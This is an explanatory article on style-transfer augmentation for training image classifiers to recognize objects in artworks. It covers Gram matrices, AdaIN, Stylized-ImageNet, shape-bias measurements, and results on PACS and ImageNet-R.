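# Style-transfer augmentation for recognizing objects in artworks

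## Why photo-trained classifiers fail on artworks, and what style transfer changes in an image

Style-transfer augmentation is a way to train image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, to handle artworks as well as photographs. Style transfer algorithms give one image the colours and textures of another while keeping its layout. Researchers use them to repaint ordinary training photographs in the styles of paintings, then train the classifier on the results. The idea is that a classifier trained on horses in many painted styles should depend less on how a horse is rendered.

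Recognizing an object whether it was photographed, painted, drawn or carved is called the cross-depiction problem. People do this easily, but computer programs do not. In *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) measured how much accuracy drops from photographs to artworks. Their collection covered 50 object classes, each about half photographs and half artworks, including paintings, cartoons and children's drawings. They represented each image by the internal responses of a neural network already trained on photographs, then fitted a simple classifier to 30 training images per class. When trained on photographs, the classifier correctly named 97% of test photographs and 73% of test artworks.

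A classifier trained on artworks scored 89% on other artworks, so about two thirds of the 24-point fall came from the kind of picture in the training set rather than from artworks being harder to classify. The remaining eight points have at least two possible sources. Artworks vary more than photographs do, and the underlying network had learned its features from photographs in every condition.

Cai and colleagues also offered a rough explanation. They compressed raw pixels to four dimensions, then measured how far the average photograph of a class was from the average artwork of the same class and from the average photographs of other classes. In about 67% of comparisons, the average artwork was further away. By this simple measure, a painted dog is often further from a photographed dog than a photographed horse is. Raw pixels are a poor stand-in for what a neural network computes, so this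 is suggestive at most, but it gives a sense of how large the obstacle is.

### Gram matrices: style as a record of what occurs together

Modern style transfer depends on the same kind of network that does the classifying, a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer has many filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of numbers (activations) that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers respond to larger, more meaningful structures.

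Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used these activations to define content and style separately. For content they took the activations of one fairly high layer, where the network still registers the objects and their arrangement but no longer fixes the exact pixels. For style they took a table of correlations between channels, the Gram matrix. If $F_{ik}$ is the activation of filter $i$ at position $k$, the entry for filters $i$ and $j$ is

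$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

The sum runs over all positions, so it discards the layout. Suppose a picture has only two positions, and one filter responds to blue and another to curved strokes. If both filters give 1 on the left and 0 on the right, their entry in the matrix is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The entry is still 1 if the blue curve moves to the right, but it drops to 0 if the blue is on the left and the curve is on the right. The matrix therefore records that blue and curves occur together, but not where. Gatys and colleagues computed it at five layers of different depths to cover both fine grain and broader patterns.

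To repaint a photograph, their algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, the mismatch with the photograph's content activations and the mismatch with the painting's Gram matrices. Usually no image matches both perfectly, so the result depends on the weights. Weighting style heavily gives a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left, while weighting content heavily gives the photograph with a faint tint of the painting. This took up to an hour for an image about 512 pixels square.

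### AdaIN: style as two numbers per channel

An hour per picture rules out repainting a training set. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the search with a single calculation, adaptive instance normalization or AdaIN. They kept only two statistics for each channel, its mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ (its spread) across all positions. If $x$ stands for a channel's activations on the content photograph and $y$ for the same channel's activations on the style picture, then

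$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

For example, a photograph might give activations of 1 and 3 at the two positions of a channel, with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1. The painting might have a mean of 5 and a spread of 2 in the same channel. Subtracting the photograph's mean and dividing by its spread gives −1 and 1. Multiplying by the painting's spread gives −2 and 2, and adding the painting's mean gives 3 and 7. The channel now has the painting's mean and spread, and the second position still has the stronger activation. Huang and Belongie give the intuition that if the channel detects a certain brushstroke, the output has as much of that brushstroke overall as the painting, distributed according to the photograph.

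A second network, the decoder, turns the altered activations back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings, and it can also handle styles that were not in the training data. They added a strength setting, $\alpha$, which blends the original activations with the altered ones. At $\alpha$ = 0 the decoder approximately reproduces the photograph, and at $\alpha$ = 1 it applies the full style. In the example above, $\alpha$ = 0.5 would give 2 and 5, halfway between the old values and the new.

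AdaIN's speed made the later experiments possible. For a picture 256 pixels square, Huang and Belongie measured about 14 seconds for the method of Gatys and colleagues and 0.027 seconds for AdaIN. One graphics card would therefore need about seven months to restyle 1.3 million photographs by the older method and about ten hours by AdaIN. But AdaIN describes style in less detail. In a layer with 512 channels, a Gram matrix has more than 130,000 distinct entries, while AdaIN transfers only 1,024 numbers, which don't record which patterns occur together. Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Style Transfer*, trace the field's later shift towards diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Some of the limits below apply to the older algorithms and may not apply to the newer ones.

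### What the repainted photograph still has in common with the original

AdaIN multiplies the values at every position in a channel by the same positive number and adds the same constant. This preserves the order of the values within each channel, so whatever stood out in the photograph still stands out in the same place. A stylized photograph of a cat therefore keeps the cat's outline in the same place, along with its head-to-body proportions, the viewpoint, and background details such as chair legs and carpet fringe.

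Artists alter all of these. *Geometric Style Transfer* (2020) cites Modigliani and El Greco, who distorted faces and bodies as a matter of personal style, and notes that neural style transfer had until then mainly transferred texture. *Deformable Style Transfer* (Kim, Kolkin and colleagues, 2020) also says that existing methods almost entirely ignore geometry, and introduces an algorithm that warps the photograph's shapes towards those of the style image. *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs* (Westlake, Cai and Hall, 2016) notes that painted people differ from photographed ones in more than brush or pencil marks. Painters also use projections that no camera produces, such as the cubist practice of showing a body from several sides at once, and they put people in a wider range of poses.

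Artists also choose how much detail to include. A cartoonist may leave out the background and most of the fur, and a portraitist may finish the face but paint the coat in a few strokes. AdaIN applies one mean and one spread to the whole picture, so it can't finish one region more carefully than another or select details to leave out.

The separation is imperfect in the other direction too. Gatys and colleagues note that their procedure changes fine structure such as edges to match the painting, so it preserves large contours better than small ones. They doubt that content and style can be fully separated, since an artist's style may include dominant forms, composition and even the choice of subject. For example, they remark that nobody can paint in the style of *The Starry Night* without including something that looks like the stars.

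### The argument for training on stylized photographs

*Style Augmentation* (2018) was an early statement of the remedy, and Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, supplied its best-known evidence. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Networks that train on photographs recognize objects largely by texture.
2. Style transfer scrambles the texture of a photograph and keeps its shape.
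3. A network that trains on such images comes to rely on shape.
4. Reliance on shape carries over to artworks, where texture is unreliable and shape persists.

If all four claims hold, training on stylized photographs should improve recognition of artworks, but evidence for one claim may not support the others.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the reliance on texture with cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They measured shape bias, the share of answers that followed the shape among those that followed either the shape or the texture. Shape bias was about 96% for people and 22% for a standard photo-trained network. It rose to 81% when the same kind of network was trained on photographs repainted by AdaIN, a result that is also relevant to the third step. The formula supports the second step only for large contours.

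The spatial arrangement of an object's parts seems to survive the change from photographs to artworks. Cai and colleagues compared several systems, including one that represents an object as a graph of eight parts and learns how stable the distances between the parts are. After training on photographs, it scored 85% on photographs and 83% on artworks, a loss of two points, while the neural network lost 24. A method that mostly counts local patches fell from 84% to 44%. But the graph system also stores two alternative appearances for each part, which its designers added to cover both photographs and art, so the arrangement of parts may not fully explain its result.

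Westlake and colleagues tested the importance of arrangement more directly. Their program finds people in paintings, and one of its layers records roughly where inside a candidate box each feature occurs. They replaced that layer with one that records only whether the feature occurs. Average precision, a detection score that rewards finding the people and penalizes false alarms, fell from 59% to 40% for their best network. The experiment shows that layout helps to recognize painted people. But this network had trained on artworks, so the result doesn't show whether a network that learns to use layout from photographs will use it well on paintings.

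"Shape" also has two meanings here. Geirhos and colleagues mean the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, while the evidence from Cai and colleagues concerns the distances between parts. A Modigliani face has the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth, but its contours would not match any photographed head. A network could become very good at following photographic contours and still fail on artworks whose makers distorted them.

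Style transfer can also improve accuracy on artworks for reasons other than the one the argument gives. *Style Augmentation* reported better accuracy when test images differed in kind from the training images, and treated this as evidence that reliance on texture causes the failures. But repainting also exposes a network to a much wider range of colours and contrasts, which alone might help on paintings without any new attention to shape. A gain on artworks therefore does not confirm the third step, and a higher shape bias is not enough to show that accuracy on artworks has improved.

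### Three kinds of test

Most of the experiments start from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Researchers report two scores on it: top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct class is among its five highest-ranked choices. The standard photo-trained network of Geirhos and colleagues, the 50-layer ResNet-50, scored 76.1% on top-1 and 92.9% on top-5. Because top-5 is more forgiving, a top-5 gain in one experiment cannot be compared directly with a top-1 gain in another.

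The choice of test images matters even more. A network can be tested on synthetic stylizations, which are photographs repainted by a style-transfer algorithm. It can also be tested on real renditions, meaning paintings, cartoons, embroideries, sculptures and other depictions that people made. The main collection of these is ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A third option is to test the network on clean photographs, unaltered pictures like those it trained on, to measure how much accuracy the method loses there. This matters because a classifier that gains three points on paintings but loses fifteen on photographs may be useless to anyone who has both.

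Synthetic stylizations are easy to make, but results on them are easy to misinterpret. A network that trains on AdaIN images and does well on new ones has learned to handle a change in the mean and spread of each feature channel. The test images keep the contours, proportions, camera viewpoint and background detail of photographs, whereas real renditions differ in these as well as in texture. If texture accounts for most of the failure on artworks, success on stylizations should predict success on renditions. But if changed geometry and missing detail account for much of it, the network can do very well on stylized photographs and gain little on real drawings. Only a test on real renditions can show which is the case.

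### PACS and what it holds out

Much of the literature on renditions uses PACS, a dataset named for its four kinds of image, or domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) assembled it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* to study domain generalization, which means training a network on some domains and testing it on one it has never seen. The 9,991 images show seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

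In the usual protocol, leave-one-domain-out, the network trains on three domains and is tested on every image of the fourth, and this is repeated until each domain has been the test set. As a baseline, Li and colleagues took AlexNet, an older network already trained on ImageNet, and continued its training on the three available domains pooled together. It scored 87.7% on unseen photos, 63.3% on unseen art paintings, 63.1% on unseen cartoons and 54.1% on unseen sketches. On average, accuracy was 20.2 points lower than when training and testing within one domain, about twice the drop on an earlier benchmark that contained only photographs. These scores are not directly comparable with ImageNet accuracies, because with only seven classes random guessing would score about 14%.

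Results are usually reported as the average over the four domains, which is 67.1% for this baseline. That average overstates performance on artworks because it includes photos, and without them it drops to 60.2%. Li and colleagues call recognizing unseen photos the least useful direction, since photographs are plentiful.

Under this protocol, when art paintings are the unseen domain, the training set still contains all the cartoons and sketches, which by the counts above make up 6,273 of 7,943 training images, or 79%. The network therefore trains on hundreds of hand-drawn horses and giraffes with simplified outlines, missing texture and empty backgrounds before it is tested on painted ones. If the styles come from paintings, stylization also exposes the network to painted textures before the test, though not to painted objects. A gain on the art-painting column shows what stylized images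 add for a network that already has drawings to learn from. To measure what they add when only photographs are available for training, one would need to train on photos alone and test on each of the other three domains.

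## Training on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles

Geirhos and colleagues trained networks only on photographs and repainted photographs, without the cartoons and sketches that help a network on PACS. They first measured how heavily photo-trained networks rely on texture. They then repainted all of ImageNet, trained the same kind of network on the result, and compared the two networks on several kinds of image.

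### Cue-conflict images and the shape-bias score

Networks trained on photographs recognized black silhouettes and edge drawings of objects far less often than people did. Both kinds of picture have almost no texture, so the result fits the idea that the networks depend on texture. But a solid black cat on a white background also looks unlike anything in ImageNet, and networks tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of image whatever cue they use. Geirhos and colleagues therefore turned to cue-conflict images, which look more natural.

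They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it could be many copies side by side, such as a group of bottles. They kept only photographs that all four of their photo-trained networks classified correctly, so an unexpected classification of a combined image can't be explained by a network failing to recognize the original.

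They combined the two sets with the slow style-transfer algorithm of Gatys and colleagues, making five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They left 80 of the 1,280 images out of the scoring because their shape and texture came from the same category, as in a bicycle with a bicycle texture. One of the other images is the cat with elephant skin. The standard ResNet-50's top prediction for the plain photograph of a cat was "tabby cat", with a probability of 71%. Its top prediction for the combined image was "Indian elephant", with 64%, and neither of its next two predictions was a cat.

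Ten people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise that limits further processing, and had a second and a half to click on one of the 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right answer. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories. Written as a formula, the score is:

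$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

If a network gives the shape category for 200 images, the texture category for 600 and something else for 400, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. The other 400 answers have no effect.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that counted. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). Another ten people still gave shape answers a substantial share of the time when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

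Many answers match neither the shape nor the texture and are left out of the score. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested six networks on the 1,200 images and found between 669 and 877 answers per network that matched either cue. The score therefore ignored between 27% and 44% of the images, and two networks with the same shape bias can differ a good deal in how often they recognize either cue. Texture bias also depends on how the images are made, and was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer. Some researchers also criticize the measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), for example, finds it counterintuitive that the score rises more after training against tiny image changes designed to fool the network than after training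 meant to strengthen the use of shape.

### Building Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by running every ImageNet photograph through AdaIN at full strength ($\alpha$ = 1). The styles came from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings from a data-science competition. For each photograph, the program picked a painting at random, cropped it to the largest possible square, shrank it to 224 pixels a side and transferred its style to the photograph.

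Choosing the styles at random makes texture useless as a clue to the class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, so the lemur photographs are repainted in the styles of nearly as many different paintings, and a lemur is no more likely than a teapot to get the brushwork of any one painting. Few of the repainted lemurs still have grey fur, so a network can't rely on it to recognize them.

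The program stylized each photograph only once, so the network saw the same repainted version on every pass through the data. More recent evidence suggests that this was a reasonable shortcut. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) compared two ways of adding variety for a smaller network, ResNet-18. One used three stylized versions of each image, drawn from 15 styles, and the other used one version of each image, drawn from 10,000 styles. The larger pool gave the bigger improvement. It also clearly beat ordinary changes of colour and contrast, which suggests that style transfer adds more than colour variety.

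Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN because it was the only practical choice for so many images, and because they wanted networks trained on SIN to be tested on a different stylization method. They made their cue-conflict test images with the algorithm of Gatys and colleagues. Training on SIN raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%, with similar changes in AlexNet and VGG-16. However, both algorithms keep the layout and large contours of a photograph, so the 81% is still a result on synthetic stylizations.

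### Accuracy on stylized photographs, and the BagNet control

Geirhos and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy for every combination of training and test set. In the table, the training set is before the arrow and the test set is after it.

| Network | Photographs → photographs | Photographs → SIN | SIN → SIN | SIN → photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
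| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The photo-trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.9% on ordinary photographs to 16.4% on repainted ones. Training on SIN instead gave 79.0% on new synthetic stylizations and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues took this asymmetry as a sign that what a network learns from SIN carries over to photographs, while what it learns from photographs does not carry over to SIN.

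The network that scored 82.6% on photographs had already trained on ImageNet photographs before it saw a stylized one, which makes the score less striking. Geirhos and colleagues report in their appendix that starting this way gave better results than training from scratch, so they did it throughout. The network may have lost much of that earlier learning during its 60 passes through SIN, which began at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) ten times the one they later used for fine-tuning. They don't give the scores for training from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the 82.6% came from SIN alone.

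The BagNet rows test whether SIN forces a network to use more than texture. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that processes an image only in small patches, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels square depending on the version. It combines evidence from many patches but can't use the spatial relations between distant parts of the image, such as the ears being above the tail. On ordinary photographs, BagNet-9 still had the right class among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time. After training on SIN, it did so 10.0% of the time on SIN.

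Small patches are therefore enough for a good score on ImageNet but not on SIN, which is what the researchers wanted to establish. They also concluded that SIN removes local texture cues and forces a network to integrate information over long distances. BagNet-33's result fits this stronger claim less well. Its patches each cover about 2% of the picture, yet it reached 48.9% on SIN, where guessing would give 0.5%, so repainting leaves a fair amount of class information in local detail, perhaps in fragments of contour such as an eye or the rim of a wheel.

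### The cost on ordinary photographs

Geirhos and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50 on the more demanding top-1 measure. The first was trained on ordinary photographs, the second on SIN alone, and the third on both as one dataset of double size. The fourth, Shape-ResNet, was the third network after further training on photographs only.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy on photographs | Mean corruption error (lower is better) | Detection in photographs | Shape bias |
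|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 76.7 | 70.7 | 22% |
| SIN | 60.18% | 77.3 | 70.6 | 81% |
| SIN and photographs | 74.59% | 69.3 | 74.0 | not reported |
| SIN and photographs, then photographs | 76.72% | 73.8 | 75.1 | not reported |

Training on SIN alone lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, which would be too large a loss for most practical purposes. Mixing in the original photographs reduced the loss to 1.5 points. After the final round of training on photographs, the network was 0.6 points more accurate than the standard one, a difference of about 295 images in a validation set of 50,000.

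The title of the paper states that increasing shape bias improves accuracy, and for ImageNet classification the evidence is the last row. Shape-ResNet started from photo-trained weights, then made 45 passes through the double dataset and 60 more through the photographs alone. The standard network was an off-the-shelf download with none of this extra training. Geirhos and colleagues report no control in which the standard network got a similar number of additional passes over photographs, so the 0.6-point gain could come from longer training as easily as from stylized images.

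The corruption results are more convincing. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. The mean corruption error averages a network's errors over the 15 types, after scaling each by AlexNet's errors. Joint training on SIN and photographs lowered it from 76.7 to 69.3 and reduced errors on 13 of the 15 types, although neither dataset contained these kinds of damage. Training on SIN alone did not improve the average, because gains on some types were offset by losses on others. Errors under impulse noise fell from 82.6 to 72.1, but errors under defocus blur rose from 74.7 to 88.8. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain so much fine detail that the network learns to rely on sharp edges, which blur destroys.

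The final round of training on photographs raised top-1 accuracy on clean images to 76.72%, but it also raised the corruption error to 73.8, so Shape-ResNet kept only 2.9 points of the 7.4-point improvement from joint training. Anyone using this recipe has to choose between greater robustness to corruption and slightly higher accuracy on clean photographs.

To test detection, Geirhos and colleagues put each network inside a system that draws boxes around objects and ran it on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. Mean average precision across object classes rose from 70.7 for the standard network to 75.1 for Shape-ResNet. They attribute the gain to shape, since a box around an object follows its outline. But the SIN-only network, which had a measured shape bias of 81%, scored 70.6. Only the two networks trained on both photographs and stylized images improved, and the one with more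 training on photographs improved more.

The paper did not test any network on artworks. It tested on stylized photographs, cue-conflict images, damaged photographs and ordinary photographs. The test images closest to drawings were edge maps and silhouettes made from photographs with software. The paper mentions cave paintings and line drawings only to remark on how easily people recognize them. Evidence about SIN's effect on recognizing objects in paintings and cartoons has to come from later tests on collections such as ImageNet-R.

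### Texture bias after fine-tuning on photographs

Shape-ResNet's recovered clean accuracy raises the question of whether it still relies on shape. Geirhos and colleagues report the shape bias of the SIN-only network but not of the two networks that also trained on photographs. Chen and colleagues measured a shape bias of 81.37% for the SIN-only network, in line with the original result. After fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs, the network followed the texture in 79.7% of the answers that counted, compared with 77.8% for the standard ResNet-50. The fine-tuned network was therefore, if anything, slightly more texture-biased than one that had never seen a stylized image.

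It isn't certain which network this was. Chen and colleagues describe it as the SIN-only network with further training on ImageNet, and a footnote points to "model_A" in the code that Geirhos and colleagues published. That description doesn't match Shape-ResNet, which was trained on SIN and photographs together before a final round on photographs. But Chen and colleagues label their network "ResNet-SIN+IN", which resembles the original paper's name for joint training, and they don't say whether it is Shape-ResNet.

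If the network found to have lost its shape bias is Shape-ResNet, then the only network that beat the standard one on clean photographs had lost its shape bias entirely, and greater reliance on shape cannot explain its better accuracy. If it is a different network, the evidence about Shape-ResNet is indirect but still supports the same conclusion. Like that network, Shape-ResNet finished with 60 passes through photographs alone, and it probably had less shape bias to lose because half of its earlier training was on photographs. Either way, the network with the 81% shape bias scored only 60.18% on clean photographs, and the 76.72% accuracy belongs to a different network.

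Chen and colleagues also tested what individual channels detect, using images in which people had outlined objects, parts, colours and textures. The SIN-only network had more colour and texture detectors than the standard network, and fewer object and part detectors. This is surprising, since the SIN-only network had supposedly learned to ignore texture. They interpret the result as a shift to simpler, more generic features that later layers can still combine into shapes. Fine-tuning on photographs moved the network back towards more object and part detectors and fewer texture detectors.

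### A reproduction on smaller datasets

Brochu (2019), in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, applied the same method to four smaller collections: photographs of dice, of cats and dogs, of 120 dog breeds and of 101 kinds of food. He stylized each collection with the published SIN code. He then took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-34 and the much smaller SqueezeNet, and trained them further on the original photographs, the stylized ones or both. The results below for ResNet-34 are top-1 accuracy for the first two collections and top-5 accuracy for the others.

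| Collection | Trained on photographs, tested on photographs | Trained on both, tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylized | Trained on both, tested on stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 99.94% | 99.97% | 50.65% | 99.76% |
| Cats and dogs | 99.15% | 99.07% | 87.42% | 96.44% |
| Dog breeds | 94.58% | 92.63% | 34.52% | 75.70% |
| Food | 92.90% | 89.73% | 18.16% | 73.31% |

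The gains on stylized test images were large for every dataset, up to 55 points for food. On the original photographs, adding stylized images to the training set made almost no difference for dice or for cats and dogs, and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points for breeds and food. Brochu concluded that the method makes networks more robust but does not clearly improve accuracy. "Robust" here means accurate on repainted versions of the same kind of photograph. He did not test on damaged photographs, cue-conflict images or artworks.

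This contradicts the original paper less than it may appear to. Brochu mixed stylized and ordinary images but did not follow up with a final round on photographs alone, and Geirhos and colleagues had also recorded a loss, of 1.5 points, at that stage. Brochu also gives a sense of which problems suffer the loss. A six-sided die and a twenty-sided die differ in shape, so a classifier can still tell them apart after repainting. A curry and a soup in similar bowls differ mostly in colour and texture, as do some breeds of dog. Brochu suggests that texture may be the best cue for such problems, in which case discouraging a network from using it will reduce accuracy on photographs.

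He also added a second output that predicts whether an image is stylized, and trained the rest of the network to make that prediction fail, so that its features would be the same for both kinds of image. On photographs, this recovered 1.2 points for breeds and 0.6 for food, but both scores stayed below those of the networks trained only on photographs.

### Later networks that trained on stylized photographs

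The networks discussed so far are all convolutional, but many current classifiers are vision transformers. These split an image into patches and can relate distant parts of an object from the first layer, because each patch exchanges information with every other. They might therefore gain less from training on SIN.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, trained a convolutional ResNet-101 and a ViT-B/16 transformer on stylized ImageNet for 300 passes each. They also trained the same two designs on photographs cut into 28-pixel squares and shuffled, which destroys an object's shape but keeps its texture. The networks trained on stylized images developed an extreme shape bias, and those trained on shuffled images developed an extreme texture bias. The stylized training made the networks more robust to damaged images, but the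 shuffled training made both designs more accurate on the original photographs, so intact texture helped more than intact shape there. Both training sets consisted of altered images, so this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost relative to training on normal photographs.

Among the ready-made networks that Heinert and colleagues scored on cue-conflict images, ViT-B/16 had a shape bias of 45.5% and ResNet-101 had one of 18.1%, so the transformer had less texture bias to correct. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found a similar pattern in semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of a photograph with the thing it belongs to. When trained without stylized images, the transformer was somewhat more robust to corruption than the convolutional network. Training with stylized images drastically improved the convolutional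 network and closed much of the gap. Even stylizing only part of the training data made a significant difference, much as mixing SIN with photographs had in 2018.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested shape recognition outside the cue-conflict test, using scenes whose elements together form an abstract shape that people see at once. A standard ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of the images, and one trained on stylized photographs did so in 14.3%. A ResNet-50 they trained on pictures that begin blurred, pale and grey and gradually sharpen, as an infant's sight does, reached 36.2%. Stylized training helped a little, but far less than its increase in shape bias from 22% to 81% would suggest.

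Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, directly tested whether networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, and counted a pair as correct only if the network recognized both animals. Networks trained on stylized images had a much higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts but scored about the same on the pairs. This result matters for artworks because the arrangement of parts seemed to survive best when Cai and colleagues moved from photographs to paintings and drawings.

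Researchers still use stylized training for its original practical benefit, which is making models more resistant to corrupted images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) applied style transfer to synthetic training images. The stylized images scored worse than the synthetic originals on a common measure of image quality but were better for training. Models trained on them, with simple random image edits added, reached 93.5% accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 50.9% on a corrupted version of the harder TinyImageNet. Siedel and colleagues report these as the best results on those benchmarks.

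## Testing stylized training on real renditions of ImageNet objects

Geirhos and colleagues did not test their networks on artworks. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected ImageNet-R, which includes artworks, and used it to compare stylized training with several other ways of making a classifier more robust.

### How the researchers collected ImageNet-R

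ImageNet's creators told the people gathering its images to take "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A few classes, such as triceratops, ended up with many renditions anyway, but ImageNet contains very little art overall. Hendrycks and colleagues built their test from the kinds of images those instructions excluded, so it shows ImageNet objects in forms that are rare in the training images.

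They searched mainly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for the name of a class plus a word such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture" or "tattoo". A search for "lighthouse cartoon" also returns pictures of other things, so paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk picked out the cartoons of lighthouses. Graduate students then checked the results again and removed images with a wrong label or more than one label.

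The researchers used only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, partly because people depict some objects, such as strawberries, far more often than others, such as radiators. They also wanted a wrong answer to be a clear mistake. With all 1,000 classes, the workers would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. The test therefore covers popular subjects that are fairly easy to tell apart, and accuracy on a museum's whole collection could well be lower.

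ImageNet-R also goes beyond paintings and drawings to include photographs of toys and sculptures, which have real light and shadow. Some of its line drawings come from ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R covers 200 of those classes, so at most 10,000 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R can come from ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped mirrored duplicates, completely black images and one wrongly collected class. Because the two collections overlap, results on them are not independent evidence.

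### Gains on renditions and losses on photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues report top-1 error (100% minus top-1 accuracy, so lower is better) on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The gap is the error on renditions minus the error on photographs. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50 except the last.

| Training | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
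|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| With stylized photographs | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152, photographs only | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

The standard network misnamed almost two thirds of the 30,000 renditions. Training with stylized photographs lowered that error by 5.4 percentage points, but the network still misnamed more than half of the renditions. The same training raised the error on 10,000 photographs by 1.0 point.

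The stylized network is almost certainly the one that Geirhos and colleagues trained on SIN and photographs together, because its error on photographs of all 1,000 classes and its mean corruption error both match theirs. The 1.0-point loss therefore comes from training on both kinds of images.

Whether stylized training is worthwhile depends on what a user wants to classify. It raises accuracy by 5.4 points on renditions and lowers it by 1.0 on photographs, so overall accuracy improves when renditions make up more than about 16% of the images. An archive of illustrations would easily exceed that share, but a phone's photo library probably would not.

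The effect of stylized training on photographs also varies with the task. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to sort Google Street View pictures of storefronts into 20 types of business. Stylized training raised the error from 27.2% to 29.9% on storefronts like those in the training set, and from 56.7% to 59.3% on storefronts in France. When they trained networks to recognize items of clothing, stylized training improved the average detection score from 77.6 to 80.2 on familiar kinds of picture. They don't explain the difference. The storefront result shows that stylized training doesn't protect against every kind of unfamiliar image. French shops differ in architecture from North American ones, and random painting styles don't prepare a network for that.

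### AugMix and DeepAugment, which use no art

AugMix alters a photograph without using any paintings. It applies random combinations of simple operations, sometimes several in a row, such as shifting the picture sideways, posterizing it (reducing its colours to a few flat levels) or solarizing it (inverting the brightest pixels). It then blends the altered versions with the original.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper, distorts each photograph by passing it through a modified network that outputs images. They used one network built to compress images (CAE) and one built to enlarge them (EDSR), either of which would normally return a picture much like the original. DeepAugment first changes the network's weights, for example by setting some to zero or flipping their signs, and also disturbs the activations at random layers as the photograph passes through.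 The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours and textures. The classifier trains on the original photographs and both distorted copies.

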